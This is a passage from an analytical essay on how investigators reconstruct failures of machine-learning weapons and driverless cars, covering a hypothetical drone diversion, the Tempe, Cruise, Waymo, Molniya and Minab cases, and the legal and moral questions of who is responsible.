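| Detector scores, aim points and motor commands | Where in the loop the error began | Usually nothing |
| Model weights and version | Whether the failure happens again on the same inputs | A copy at base, if the developers keep every version |
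| Software configuration, including thresholds and maps | Which handwritten rules applied | A copy at base, unless the crew changed a setting before launch |
| Training images, labels and their sources | Whether the conditions were familiar, and whether anyone altered the data | The developer's archive |
| Operator inputs | Which object the pilot chose, and when | The ground station's recording |
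| Interference logs | Whether jamming or false signals came before the failure | Recordings from receivers elsewhere |

Much of this evidence can be kept on the ground. Before each launch, a crew can save the exact model and settings and record a hash of each file, a short code that changes if anyone alters the file. This takes almost no effort, and without it a force that retrains its detector every month may not know which version flew.

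The hardest evidence to recover is the record of what happened on board after the drone lost its link. A colour camera recording 640 by 480 pixels at 20 images a second produces about 22 gigabytes in a 20-minute flight. That fits on a cheap memory card, but the warhead would probably destroy the card. The drone could transmit a much smaller log of scores and commands, though not through heavy jamming. Researchers have also proposed an "ethical black box", a flight recorder for robots, and *AUDITA* (2026) extends the idea to groups of autonomous systems. On a strike drone, a recorder tough enough to survive the explosion would add weight, and the enemy might recover it.

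### A drone that turns away from its target

Suppose a drone on a test range locks onto a tank, turns away three seconds before impact and hits a tractor 25 metres to the right. The drone carries a dummy warhead, so its memory card survives. The figures are invented, but a real investigation would follow much the same steps.

The investigators first preserve the evidence. They copy the card without starting the drone's computer, because starting it might overwrite the log. They also save the ground station's recording and the model version at base, and keep a few unused drones from the same batch.

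Investigators then build a timeline by converting the times from several clocks to one scale. Witnesses' times are seldom accurate enough. Seegers, Kneissl and colleagues (2026), in *From Ambiguous Tickets to Ranked Hypotheses*, studied failures of Volvo's driverless mining trucks and found that a reported time could be several minutes late, whereas automated log analysis needs a window of a few seconds. Their system searches the logs for the last moment of normal operation and the first error.

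In the drone's log, jamming cuts the satellite signal 9 seconds before impact. At 3.4 seconds before impact, dust blows across the tank, and the tank's score falls from 0.81 to 0.38. The detector gives the tractor a "tank" score of 0.52. A tenth of a second later the aim point jumps to the tractor, then the motor commands change, and then the drone turns. This sequence counts against a sticking control surface, which would have turned the drone before the motor commands changed.

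The range crew had blamed the jamming, and an early theory like this can steer an investigation. In early experiments by Seegers and colleagues, a single AI agent tended to adopt whatever cause the person reporting the fault had suggested. The researchers now have several language models analyse the fault separately, and they give the suggestion to only one of them. They keep the suggestion because in one of their 12 test cases, only the model that received it found a fully correct explanation.

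The investigators then replay the recorded images through the same model on the same type of processor. If the scores match the log and the aim point jumps at the same image, they have reproduced the failure without the motors, the airframe or the radio.

The investigators can now change one factor at a time. When they restore the satellite position, the aim point still jumps to the tractor, so the jamming was not necessary for the failure. When they edit out either the dust or the tractor, the aim point stays on the tank. It also stays there when they require a new target to outscore the old one by 0.2, because the tractor outscored the tank by only 0.14. The failure needed the dust, the tractor and a rule that allowed the aim point to switch targets on a small difference in score. The learned detector gave the bad scores, but an engineer wrote the rule that acted on them, so "machine-learning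 failure" would describe only part of the cause.

Changing one factor at a time can mislead investigators if two causes were each enough to produce the failure. If the jamming alone would also have diverted the drone, the failure would still occur after removing either the dust or the jamming, and neither would appear to be a cause. Investigators therefore need to change some factors in pairs.

Finally, the investigators compare the mission's images with the training data. Suppose only 12 of 40,000 training images of tanks show dust in front of the vehicle. That suggests distribution shift but doesn't establish it, because almost any image is rare in some respect. A better test is to collect 200 new images of tanks behind dust and 200 of tanks in clear air. If the score falls below 0.5 in 120 of the dusty images and 4 of the clear ones, dust is a weakness. The investigators should also check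 the logs of successful flights. If the drone has flown through dust 30 times without trouble, something besides dust must have contributed to the failure.

### Why a replay may not match

A replay can give a different result even when the investigators have the right model. One reason is that the laboratory computer may process images faster than the drone did. If the drone's processor was hot and managed only 15 of the camera's 20 images a second, the tracker skipped a quarter of them. Tracking is easier with all 20, so in the replay the tracker may never lose the tank.

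Different hardware can also give slightly different answers, because chips that do many sums in parallel may add the same numbers in a different order, which changes the rounding. In the 32-bit arithmetic common in neural networks, adding 1 to 100 million and then subtracting 100 million gives 0, because 100,000,001 is rounded to 100 million. Subtracting first and then adding gives 1. The differences are normally tiny, but one of them can push a score across a threshold, and the control loop can enlarge the effect.

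The log may also lack an input that the tracker used, such as a picture of the target stored before the recording began or a message from another drone. If the log contains compressed video, the images will differ slightly from those the network received. The best protection is to record intermediate results, such as scores and aim points, as well as the inputs. Investigators can then find the first image at which the replay differs from those results, and use it to work out what is missing.

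If investigators change something that alters the flight, the recorded images no longer match what the weapon would have seen, so they need a simulator, as testers of a new steering policy do. Many automated methods for diagnosing failures in driverless cars must rerun the scenario, so Seegers and colleagues designed theirs to work from a single recording.

Software meant to explain a network's decision is a poor substitute for these tests. A common kind draws a heat map over the image to mark the pixels that most affected the score. If the map highlights the dust, investigators have good reason to edit out the dust and run the image again, but the map alone doesn't establish that the dust changed the decision. In 2018 Julius Adebayo and colleagues found that some popular tools drew much the same map after the researchers replaced many of a network's learned numbers with random ones. Editing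 has a weakness too, because a grey patch over the tractor is itself unfamiliar to the network. Investigators should try several replacements, such as grass, bare soil or a different vehicle.

Experts may still disagree about what went wrong, even after the faulty code has been located. In the Volvo study, the AI system ranked the faulty file among its top three candidates in 10 of 12 cases. But when two engineers compared its explanations with the known repairs, one accepted an explanation in 9 cases and the other in only 4.

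### What each explanation predicts

| Explanation | What full logs would show | If only wreckage and outside video survive |
|---|---|---|
| Mechanical fault | The drone's movement departs from its commands | A broken part may be visible, unless the blast destroyed it |
| Programming error | Replay fails in the same way, and correcting a line of code or a rule removes the failure | Looks like distribution shift |
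| Distribution shift | Replay fails in the same way, and removing the unfamiliar condition removes the failure | Looks like a programming error, a decoy or tampering |
| Jamming or false signals | Navigation or link data change first, and replacing them removes the failure | Receivers nearby may have recorded the interference |
| Decoy or deceptive paint | As for distribution shift, with a planted object or pattern in the image | Looks like distribution shift, unless someone finds the decoy |
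| Tampered training data | The failure follows a particular cue, and the training archive contains altered files or labels | Looks like distribution shift |
| Operator error | The software follows a wrong click or setting correctly | The ground station's recording may settle it |

Without logs from the drone, investigators may be unable to tell whether the cause was a programming error, distribution shift, a decoy or tampered data, because in each case a working aircraft can fly accurately into the wrong object. The Lancet that struck debris in 2024 is an example. Even complete flight logs may not show whether training data was tampered with or mislabelled by mistake. If 300 training images of tractors are labelled as tanks, the network learns the same error whether a saboteur or a tired contractor labelled them, and investigators would need a record of who changed the files to tell which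 it was.

### Tempe, 2018

The fullest public model of such an inquiry concerns a car. On the night of 18 March 2018, a Volvo that Uber was using to test its self-driving software struck and killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), an independent federal agency, found no mechanical defect that could have affected the car. Its investigators checked Uber's log against the car's factory-fitted recorders, which agreed on the car's movements. From a playback of Uber's data, they established how the software had labelled the woman:

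| Seconds before impact | Label | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | Other | Stationary |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternating between vehicle and other | Alternating between stationary and along the next lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the next lane |
| 1.5 | Other | Stationary, partly in the car's way |
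| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's own lane |

The sensors detected the woman in good time, but whenever Uber's program changed her label, it treated her as a new object and stopped using her earlier positions to predict her path, so it never identified her as crossing. It also never labelled her a pedestrian. Its designers had not provided for people crossing away from a crosswalk, though Uber's test drivers told investigators that they routinely met such people.

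The software detected an emergency 1.2 seconds before impact but delayed braking for one second. Uber had programmed this delay because it was worried about false alarms, and it expected the person in the driver's seat to take over, though the car gave no alert when the delay began. Even after the delay, the software would brake hard only if that could prevent the collision altogether. It sounded an alarm and planned a gentle slowdown 0.2 seconds before impact, and the car hit the pedestrian at 39 miles per hour.

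Judging by the board's figures, removing the delay alone would have helped little, because Uber also limited how quickly braking could build up, to 5 metres per second squared for each second. If the car had begun braking at once within that limit, the impact would have been at about 35 miles per hour, according to a rough calculation from its speed and position. With the limit of 20 that Uber adopted afterwards, the impact would have been at about 23 miles per hour.

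Two companies ran larger counterfactual tests. Volvo simulated the crash with its own emergency braking switched on, which Uber had disabled during automated driving, partly because the two systems' radars interfered. The car missed the woman in 17 of 20 variations on her movements and hit her at under 10 miles per hour in the other three. Uber simulated the crash with its September 2018 software, which braked more than four seconds before the original impact and avoided her. Both results are plausible, but each company had an interest in the outcome. Volvo also assumed perfect sensors, and Uber changed so much between software versions that its test can't show which change made the difference.

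The NTSB also investigated the driver and Uber's test division. The driver was streaming a television show on a phone and had looked down for 34 per cent of the time the car was moving. The board judged that an attentive driver would probably have had time to avoid the crash or make it less severe. It then asked why nobody had noticed the driver's inattention. The test division had no safety department or formal safety plan, rarely checked the videos of its drivers, and had cut the crew from two people to one about five months before the crash. An inquiry limited to the classifier would have missed these problems, and a weapons programme can have the same organisational faults.

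### Cruise and Waymo

The 2023 Cruise accident in San Francisco shows what an inquiry can miss when the company involved commissions it. Koopman (2024), in *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash*, reconstructed the accident from two reports that Cruise paid for, one by lawyers and one, partly redacted, by engineers. Both excluded safety engineering from their scope. The engineers identified no hardware or software failure, even though the car had mistaken its impact with a woman for a side collision and started moving again about a twentieth of a second after it stopped. A camera had her legs in view throughout. Cruise's remote assistants apparently knew almost at once that the car had dragged her, but its crisis team realised this only the next morning, and the company did not volunteer the information to regulators.

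In 2026 the NTSB began investigating why Waymo's driverless cars kept passing stopped school buses. Waymo told the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration in *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) that cars that had stopped or were stopping for a bus could set off again before the bus's lights went off or its stop arm folded in. Waymo finished installing corrected software on 17 November 2025.

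On 12 January 2026 a Waymo in Austin, Texas, stopped for a school bus and then drove past it. According to the preliminary findings in NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), the car had sent a remote assistant in Michigan the question "is this a school bus with active signals?", and the assistant had answered "No". An investigator with only the car's camera images and movements might have mistaken this for the old fault and blamed the car's recognition software. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Collision with Student Pedestrian* (2026) covers a Waymo that hit a nine-year-old in Santa Monica eleven days later. In that inquiry, investigators can also check the car's own video against footage from a school's surveillance camera.

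A repair also tests the explanation of the failure it was based on. On 6 November 2026 NHTSA opened a query into 2,895 Waymo vehicles. According to the NHTSA filing quoted in Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026), "a majority" of the incidents the agency had identified happened after the repair. The repair may have been inadequate, or the later incidents may have had other causes, such as wrong answers from remote staff. The agency might also have counted incidents over a longer period after the repair than before it, and Waymo says it has had no citations since March. In *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents*, Koopman expected the board's final report to take 12 to 24 months. A drone developer who retrains monthly would have replaced the model at least a dozen times by then.

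### Zaporizhzhia, July 2026

On 6 July 2026, a Russian Molniya drone exploded near a petrol station in Zaporizhzhia and killed a 19-year-old student and two men. The examiners belonged to the side under attack. Nearly everything public about the drone's software comes from one August article in The New York Times, based on Ukrainian officials, drone experts and forensic investigators. Meduza's *NYT*, The Insider, Gizmodo's *Fully AI-Guided Russian Drones Have Reportedly Killed Ukrainian Civilians* and Semafor's *Fully autonomous Russian drone kills three Ukrainians* (2026) all draw on that article, so they do not independently confirm it.

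The physical findings are fairly strong. According to Meduza, the examiners found cameras but no antennas for contacting an operator, and none of the roughly six drones in the group was transmitting. The drones contained Nvidia Jetson Orin modules, small computers that cost a few hundred dollars. Ukrainian officials said the module in the drone that struck the city was unencrypted, so experts could view its stored terrain images and read code listing the kinds of target it had been trained to recognise. TechRadar's *Autonomous AI Russian 'Molniya' drone could be using the Nvidia Jetson Orin* had already reported a Molniya with a camera, a computer and no visible control antenna.

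The account of the last seconds goes beyond these findings. Operators reportedly sent the drone to that petrol station, and its software was to pick the final target, probably propane tanks. According to The Insider, the drone failed to get round a nearby building and exploded.

The missing antenna is good evidence that nobody was steering the drone at the end, but a drone following a fixed route wouldn't need one either. The terrain images are consistent with ordinary navigation, which missiles could do without learned software decades ago. The list of target types is the best evidence that the drone could choose its own targets. It doesn't show what the drone chose that day, because a detector that can recognise a propane tank may not have recognised one before the crash. Nobody has published a log of the detector's scores or aim points.

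The cause of the collision has not been established. The drone may have had no means of avoiding buildings. Wind, damage or an error in its estimated position may have put it off course, or it may have made a late turn towards the tanks. The drone apparently carried a trained model, but calling the crash a machine-learning failure would be a guess.

Outsiders can check only part of the account. Ukrainian officials showed reporters the largely intact wreckage of two similar drones, and Nvidia confirmed from photographs that the modules were its own. Meduza notes that the article doesn't show the wreckage of the drone that killed the three people. Russia has not acknowledged the incident. If the unencrypted module still holds a working model, Ukraine could run it on images of the petrol station taken along the drone's approach. If the model marked the tanks as targets, the account would be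 more convincing, though not proven.

### Safety boards and secrecy

After a serious aircraft accident, the US Air Force usually runs two inquiries. One of them, the safety investigation, is meant only to prevent future accidents. Its investigators can promise confidentiality to witnesses and contractors. The statements of those witnesses and contractors are *privileged*, as are the investigators' analysis and recommendations. The Air Force keeps this material from the public and may not use it to discipline anyone. In 1984 the Supreme Court ruled that the Air Force could withhold such statements from a freedom-of-information request.

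An Accident Investigation Board then prepares a report for release. The safety investigators give the board their factual evidence but not the privileged material, and it has to reach its own opinion. These reports can be frank. D'Urso's *Pilot's Accidental Fuel Shutoff Caused OA-1K Skyraider II Crash* (2026) describes one released in June 2026, which found that a trainee pilot brought down an OA-1K aircraft near Oklahoma City by closing the engine's fuel valve instead of the valve for a fuselage tank. The board's report also cited the pilot's overload, poor crew communication and badly ordered priorities after the engine stopped.

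The case for privilege is that people speak more freely when their words can't be used against them. An engineer who suspects that colleagues skipped a test is more likely to mention it in confidence. *AUDITA* similarly separates blame-free analysis from providing evidence to courts and insurers, but uses one certified record for both. However, a record of events can't replace what the engineer knows about the skipped test.

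This arrangement suits weapons that use machine learning less well than it suits aircraft. The public boards deal mainly with deaths and expensive losses, so a strike drone worth a few thousand dollars that lands in an empty field would be unlikely to qualify for one. The services also generally don't count damage by enemy action as an accident, so if a drone follows a decoy, officials may have to decide which kind of inquiry to hold before they know the cause. When no public board reports, outsiders depend on what the manufacturer chooses to announce, as they did for the cause of the YFQ-42A crash.

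Secrecy does more harm when many developers build on the same parts. If a privileged inquiry found that dust causes a YOLO-derived detector to switch targets, the service could warn its own units, but an ally or a small company using the same free software might learn of the weakness only from its own accident. Researchers would also have no count of such failures, so they could not estimate how common they are.

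A military has good reason to withhold such a finding, because an enemy who read it could cause the same failure by parking tractors beside tanks and throwing up dust. It could publish the type of failure without naming the model or the exact conditions, or wait until the whole fleet had new software. Waiting helps only if the new software removes the weakness, and retraining doesn't always do that.

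## Who is responsible when no one intended the outcome

An inquiry may establish that dust, a nearby tractor and a lenient switching rule together diverted a drone from a tank, without settling who is responsible. Suppose the same drone flies in a war, with a live warhead, and kills the farmer on the tractor. Three months earlier, the manufacturer had told the army's procurement office that the detector often lost tanks behind dust. An official there filed the warning but never passed it on. The captain who launched the drone followed the manual, which didn't mention dust.

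| Question | What decides it | Answer in this case |
|---|---|---|
| Technical cause | Which changes would have prevented the strike | The dust, the tractor and the switching rule |
| Moral responsibility | Who could have known better and acted differently | Mainly the official who filed the warning |
| Criminal guilt | Whether someone committed a defined crime with the required state of mind | Probably nobody for a war crime, though the official may have neglected a duty under military law |
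| Civil liability | Whether someone owes the family compensation | Perhaps the manufacturer, but a US contractor that warned the government has a strong defence |
| State responsibility | Whether the state's forces broke an international rule | The state, if passing on the warning was a feasible precaution |

Moral and legal responsibility can change even when the technical cause does not. If the manufacturer had kept the weakness secret, it would bear most of the moral responsibility and have a much weaker legal defence.

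### The responsibility gap

In this example an official did something wrong. Some philosophers argue that a learning machine can do harm for which nobody did anything wrong, and they call this the *responsibility gap*. Andreas Matthias introduced the term in *The Responsibility Gap* (2004). The argument runs roughly as follows:

1. People are responsible for what a machine does only if they control it, which requires knowing how it will behave and being able to make it behave otherwise.
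2. A learning machine acts on rules that came from its training or its experience in use, not from a programmer.
3. In some situations, therefore, neither the manufacturer nor the operator can predict or prevent what it does.
4. So nobody is responsible for what it does in those situations.

Matthias concluded that society must either give up such machines or accept the gap. Robert Sparrow's *Killer Robots* (2007) applies a similar argument to weapons and adds a premise about war:

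1. It is wrong to fight with a weapon unless someone can justly answer for the deaths it causes.
2. The programmers can't, if they were open about the weapon's limits and it then made a choice they neither predicted nor encouraged.
3. The commander can't, because the weapon's choice of target did not follow from the commander's orders.
4. The machine can't, because it doesn't suffer, so nobody can punish it.
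5. There is no one else, so it is wrong to use the weapon.

Sparrow compares autonomous weapons to child soldiers, who act independently enough that the adults who armed them cannot control every shot, but do not understand enough to be fully responsible themselves. He was writing about machines much more autonomous than a drone with last-mile targeting.

Matthias's argument is strongest for machines that keep learning in use, whereas developers freeze most fielded models. Frozen models are still unpredictable, though, because nobody can list every image that will fool a detector. Whether someone is responsible for a failure therefore depends on how much a person must be able to predict. An artillery officer who can't say where each shell will land is still responsible for shelling a village. Similarly, developers can measure how often a detector fails in snow, even if they don't know which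 snowy images will fool it.

### Commanders, institutions and states

The best reply to Sparrow is that commanders are responsible for the decision to deploy. If a commander knows that a drone fails 82 per cent of the time in snow and launches it beside a hospital in a snowstorm, the commander is to blame for what follows, whichever vehicle the drone targets. A commander who never read the test report is also to blame, because reading it was part of the job.

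Armed forces already know something about how often these systems make mistakes. *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon's AI targeting push* (Livingstone, 2026) cites Pentagon data showing that Maven, a targeting system, identified objects correctly about 60 per cent of the time, compared with 84 per cent for human analysts. Maven's accuracy fell below 30 per cent in bad weather or poor visibility. Karen Gibson, a retired general and former intelligence director at US Central Command, said that a commander would ultimately answer for a lethal strike, "not a machine or a software engineer".

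A defender of Sparrow can object that this makes the commander responsible for taking a risk but not for the farmer's death, and that a commander who took a small risk with a well-tested weapon did nothing wrong. That is true, and it means some deaths would be nobody's fault, but conventional weapons cause such deaths too. A shell with a hidden crack can fall short even though everyone who made, stored and fired it was careful. Thomas Simpson and Vincent Müller argue in *Just War and Robots' Killings* (2016) that society can set a tolerance for failures, as it does for other engineered products, and blame those who exceed it. This is persuasive where someone has set a tolerance and measured the failure rate, but for most weapons that use machine learning, nobody has publicly done either.

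Responsibility can also be shared, as Marcus Schulzke argued in *Autonomous Weapons and Distributed Responsibility* (2013). Politicians, commanders and developers all shape what an autonomous weapon does, so each may deserve part of the blame. But if twenty people each made a small, excusable mistake, their combined blame may be very small even though the result was terrible. An army can reduce this problem by deciding in advance who signs for the training data, the alarm threshold and the launch.

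Article 91 of Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions makes a state responsible for all acts by members of its armed forces, and a drone is part of those forces' equipment. A victim's government therefore doesn't need to work out which officer or programmer was at fault, but the state must have broken a rule. If its forces took every feasible precaution and the drone still killed a civilian, many lawyers would say the state broke no rule and owes nothing.

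Together, these replies narrow Sparrow's responsibility gap to failures that nobody could reasonably have foreseen. In practice, a lack of evidence is probably a bigger problem. Without a record of who knew about a weakness, nobody can blame a commander for ignoring it. After the Zaporizhzhia strike, nobody could even establish publicly why the drone crashed where it did.

### Why war-crimes law fits poorly

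Criminal law usually requires a guilty mind, which is missing in an accident. The Rome Statute, the treaty behind the International Criminal Court (ICC), makes it a war crime to intentionally direct attacks against civilians. Unless a crime's definition provides otherwise, the accused must have meant to cause the result or known that it would follow in the ordinary course of events. The captain who aimed at a tank neither meant to hit civilians nor knew that the weapon would.

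Lawyers disagree about whether recklessness, which means knowingly taking an unjustified risk, is ever enough for a war crime conviction. In 2003 the UN tribunal for the former Yugoslavia convicted Stanislav Galić, a Bosnian Serb general, for attacks during the siege of Sarajevo. Its judges held that attacking civilians "wilfully" includes doing so recklessly, but not negligently. In 2009, in the case of Jean-Pierre Bemba, a Congolese militia leader, judges at the International Criminal Court held that the Rome Statute's general rule on intent excludes recklessness. The same launch of an autonomous weapon could therefore be a crime before one court but not before another.

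Failure rates make it hard to decide whether a commander knew that a weapon would attack the wrong target. Suppose a commander launches 1,000 drones, each with an independent 1 per cent chance of doing so. The chance of at least one wrong attack is 1 − 0.99<sup>1000</sup>, or 99.996 per cent, so the commander is practically certain that one will happen. If courts judged the whole campaign at once, almost any general with enough artillery would count as knowing that civilians would die by mistake. Judging each attack separately avoids that, because the risk in each is small, but it also lets a commander take that risk thousands of times without ever meeting the test for knowledge.

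*Command responsibility* has a lower threshold, but it doesn't solve this problem because it requires a crime by a subordinate. Under the Rome Statute, military commanders are guilty if they knew or should have known that their forces were committing crimes, or were about to, and failed to take reasonable steps to prevent or punish them. A drone can't commit a crime because it has no intent, and if the soldiers who launched it had no guilty intent either, there is no crime for which the commander can be held responsible. The doctrine would still apply if a crew deliberately set a drone to attack civilians and its commander knew and did nothing.

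### Reviewing a weapon before anyone uses it

Lawyers can also examine a weapon before it harms anyone. Article 36 of Additional Protocol I requires states to determine whether international law would prohibit a new weapon "in some or all circumstances". Few states are known to carry out such reviews regularly. The United States is not a party to the protocol but has its own long-standing review process, which Directive 3000.09 also applies to autonomous weapons.

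Reviewers of a rifle can concentrate on the injuries it causes because the soldier chooses the target. An autonomous weapon makes part of that choice, so its reviewers also have to judge whether it can tell a soldier from a civilian well enough. There is no agreed standard for how well it must do this. Military manuals and courts use phrases such as "reasonable belief" for human attackers, and it is not obvious how to turn that into an error rate for a detector.

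The ICRC considers that a weapon needs a new review if a modification alters its function. Retraining a network to recognise a new kind of vehicle arguably meets that test, but retraining it to work better in fog may not. Some lawyers propose repeated reviews after deployment for weapons that would keep learning in the field. These reviews would find unlawful behaviour only after the weapon had learned it and perhaps acted on it.

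Reviews concentrate on a weapon's normal and expected use, so they are not designed to catch rare malfunctions, but they do help assign blame. If reviewers record that a weapon's detector is unreliable in dust, an officer who later launches the weapon into dust will find it hard to claim that nobody could have known.

### War torts

Even a perfect system of blame would leave a victim's family without compensation if nobody had been at fault. *War Torts* (2016), by the American law professor Rebecca Crootof, proposes that states pay for serious violations of the laws of war by their autonomous weapons, whether or not anyone meant or foresaw the harm. A tort is a wrong for which a court can order compensation without convicting anyone of a crime. Crootof later extended the idea to harm from other weapons and from lawful attacks.

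Under a similar rule in a 1972 space treaty, a state that launches a satellite is liable for damage the satellite does on the ground, with no need to prove fault. When a Soviet satellite scattered radioactive debris over northern Canada in 1978, Canada claimed about 6 million Canadian dollars, and the Soviet Union agreed to pay 3 million.

Such a rule would give states a reason to reduce failures that no test had revealed. But a state that pays only when its autonomous weapons go wrong might return to unguided artillery, which could kill more civilians. Crootof's broader version avoids this by covering other weapons too, but it would cost states more and they would be less likely to agree to it. The family would still have to show whose drone it was, which states at war seldom disclose.

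### Suing the manufacturer

In the United States, the *government-contractor defence* protects many arms manufacturers. It comes from *Boyle v. United Technologies*, a 1988 Supreme Court case about a Marine helicopter that crashed into the sea. The co-pilot drowned, and his family argued that water pressure had held the escape hatch shut because it opened outwards. By five votes to four, the court ruled that a manufacturer is not liable for a design defect in military equipment if three conditions hold:

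- The government approved reasonably precise specifications.
- The equipment met those specifications.
- The supplier warned the government about dangers that the supplier knew of and the government didn't.

It is unclear how well a neural network fits these conditions, because a contract can't specify what a detector will do with every image the way it can specify the angle of a hatch. If officials asked only for 95 per cent accuracy, a court might find that they never approved the design that failed. The manufacturer's position is stronger if officials examined the training data and accepted the finished model. The duty to warn covers only what the manufacturer actually knows, so by itself it gives the manufacturer little reason to look for other weaknesses.

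A second obstacle is that American law bars claims for harm done by US forces in combat. Families of the passengers on the Iranian airliner that the USS Vincennes shot down sued the US government and companies that had built the ship's Aegis system. A federal appeals court dismissed the case, *Koohi v. United States*, on these grounds in 1992. The Iranian victims' families received compensation only because the US and Iranian governments negotiated a settlement in 1996. The United States agreed to pay $61.8 million without accepting legal liability.

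A family that sues over a military aircraft accident also has difficulty proving the cause, because a federal statute stops courts from considering the accident board's opinion about it. The family can use the board's facts, such as the flight data, but needs its own experts to explain them. If a learned component was involved, those experts might need to rerun a classified model, which the government may refuse to release.

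The European Union's 2024 Product Liability Directive is much more favourable to victims. Member states must apply it to products sold from 9 December 2026. It treats software, including AI, as a product and makes manufacturers liable for defects without proof of negligence. Courts can order a company to disclose evidence, and they can presume a defect if one is likely but the technology makes it excessively difficult to prove. Free software developed outside a business is exempt, but a company that builds it into a commercial product can be liable. The directive has no equivalent of the *Boyle* defence, though nobody has tested it on a weapon used in battle.

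### The moral crumple zone

If manufacturers are hard to sue and commanders are hard to prosecute, the blame may fall on whoever was nearest the controls. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish called that person a *moral crumple zone* in a 2019 article of the same name. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. In her metaphor, an operator with little control absorbs the blame, which protects the technology and the company behind it. Her examples include the Three Mile Island accident and the 2009 loss of Air France flight 447, whose pilots had to take over suddenly when the autopilot disconnected.

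The Tempe crash fits the pattern. In 2019 prosecutors declined to charge Uber, despite its decisions about software and staffing. They did charge the driver, who pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years' probation. The blame was one-sided, though the driver had been watching a television show and deserved some of it.

*Drivers are blamed more than their automated cars when both make mistakes* (Edmond Awad, Sydney Levine and colleagues, 2020) partly supports the idea. Participants judged imaginary accidents in which a human and a machine shared control of a car. When only one made a mistake, participants blamed that one more, whether human or machine. When both made mistakes, participants blamed the machine less than they otherwise would have.

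Military investigations have blamed both equipment and operators. US Central Command cleared the Patriot crew that shot down the British Tornado and blamed the aircraft's identification equipment. *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026) reports that investigators blamed the Vincennes shootdown on human error by an overwhelmed crew. The captain later received a medal for his service in command. Armed forces have a reason to protect their people as well as their equipment, which may be why operators sometimes take the blame without being punished.

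With a strike drone, investigators could blame either the operator or the tracker, because the recording of the operator's click usually survives and the tracker's scores don't. If the recording clearly shows a click on the tank, the operator is not at fault. If it is blurred or missing, an investigator may find it easier to assume a careless click than to prove that the tracker switched targets.

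### The Minab school strike

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the American and Israeli war on Iran, two US Tomahawk cruise missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab during lessons. The strike led to the most serious recent dispute over AI and blame, although it did not involve an autonomous weapon. Crust News' *Hegseth Buries the Minab School Report Until After the Midterms* (2026) gives the local prosecutor's final count as 156 dead, including 120 pupils. Iranian state media put the toll at 168.

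The missiles flew to coordinates that US forces had given them, so the dispute is about how the school got on the target list. Suspicion fell on Maven, a system Palantir builds for the Pentagon that combines satellite images, drone video and intercepted signals and recommends targets and weapons. According to Livingstone, Maven also used Anthropic's model Claude to rank targets, and US forces struck more than 1,000 of them in the first 24 hours. More than 120 House Democrats asked whether Maven had identified the school as a target. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that Central Command declined to comment on whether AI had a role.

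In Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*, former military officials blamed people, pointing to out-of-date data that humans had compiled and fed into Maven. The school had once been part of a Revolutionary Guard base. Satellite images described by Michigan Public (2026) show that it was walled off between 2013 and 2016, but a Defense Intelligence Agency database still listed it as part of the base.

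*Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children* (Erfan, 2026) summarises a more complicated account that Bloomberg published in September, based on officials involved in the Pentagon's unreleased inquiry. An analyst had noticed the changes by 2019 but recorded them in a system that was not connected to the main database. The Pentagon had cut its civilian-protection staff by about 90 per cent, and Central Command's team had shrunk from ten people to one. No civilian-protection specialist reviewed the site. Some staff reportedly expected Maven to flag outdated intelligence, but it didn't. Erfan's headline overstates AI's role, since the officials listed overreliance on AI as one of several factors.

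Palantir replied that it is not responsible for the underlying data or for finding gaps in it, and that there was no evidence its software was at fault. After the strike, it added a function to Maven that re-examines intelligence for inconsistencies. This suggests that such a check was technically possible, though it doesn't prove the earlier version was defective.

These accounts conflict less than the headlines do. People made the wrong entry, and people decided to check targets at a pace that left little chance of finding it. Striking 1,000 targets in a day means striking one every 86 seconds on average. Nobody has published evidence that a trained network mistook the school for a military building. It is still disputed whether staff would have found the error if they had not relied on Maven. Better software might also have helped. Some targeting experts hope automatic comparison with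 public maps will catch such mistakes, according to The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*.

Futurism reported that officials told The New York Times the strike was ultimately "human error", regardless of how the target was selected. On that view, software can never be at fault. This comes close to Elish's crumple zone, in which a human operator takes the blame for an automated system's failure, except that nobody has publicly named an operator.

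The Pentagon had not released its findings by 26 November, O'Connor reports. The fullest official findings so far come from a fact-finding mission that reports to the UN Human Rights Council. On 17 September it found "reasonable grounds" to believe that the United States had committed the war crime of launching an indiscriminate attack. The mission concluded that the school building was the intended point of impact, according to Gulf News' *UN-backed experts cite possible US war crimes in Iran strikes*. This means that US forces hit the building they aimed at, not that they knew it was a school. Anzalone (2026), in *UN Report*, quotes the mission's view that the failure went "beyond mere negligence" and amounted to recklessness.

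The finding depends on the unsettled question of whether recklessness is enough. The mission also worked without answers from Washington. *The Iran IIFFM's Unconvincing War Crimes Analysis* (Opinio Juris, 2026) rejects the mission's reasoning on war crimes, and Rona (2026), in *Parsing the UN Fact-Finding Mission's Report on U.S. Strikes in Iran*, thinks the mission could have made a more convincing case. The White House and the State Department dismissed the report altogether.

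State responsibility is easier to establish because it doesn't depend on any individual's guilt. Amnesty International UK's *New investigation demands accountability for deadly US strike on school* holds the United States responsible for failing to take all feasible precautions. That claim is strong because the site had been changing visibly for a decade.

Individuals could also be found guilty under American military law. A legal analysis quoted in Lawyers, Guns & Money's *Minab Revisited* (2026) favours Article 92 of the military code, which covers neglect of duty and doesn't require intent to hit a school. It might apply to an officer who should have had the target checked, but it would not apply to Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth, who ordered the staff cuts, because he is a civilian.

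### International rules after November 2026

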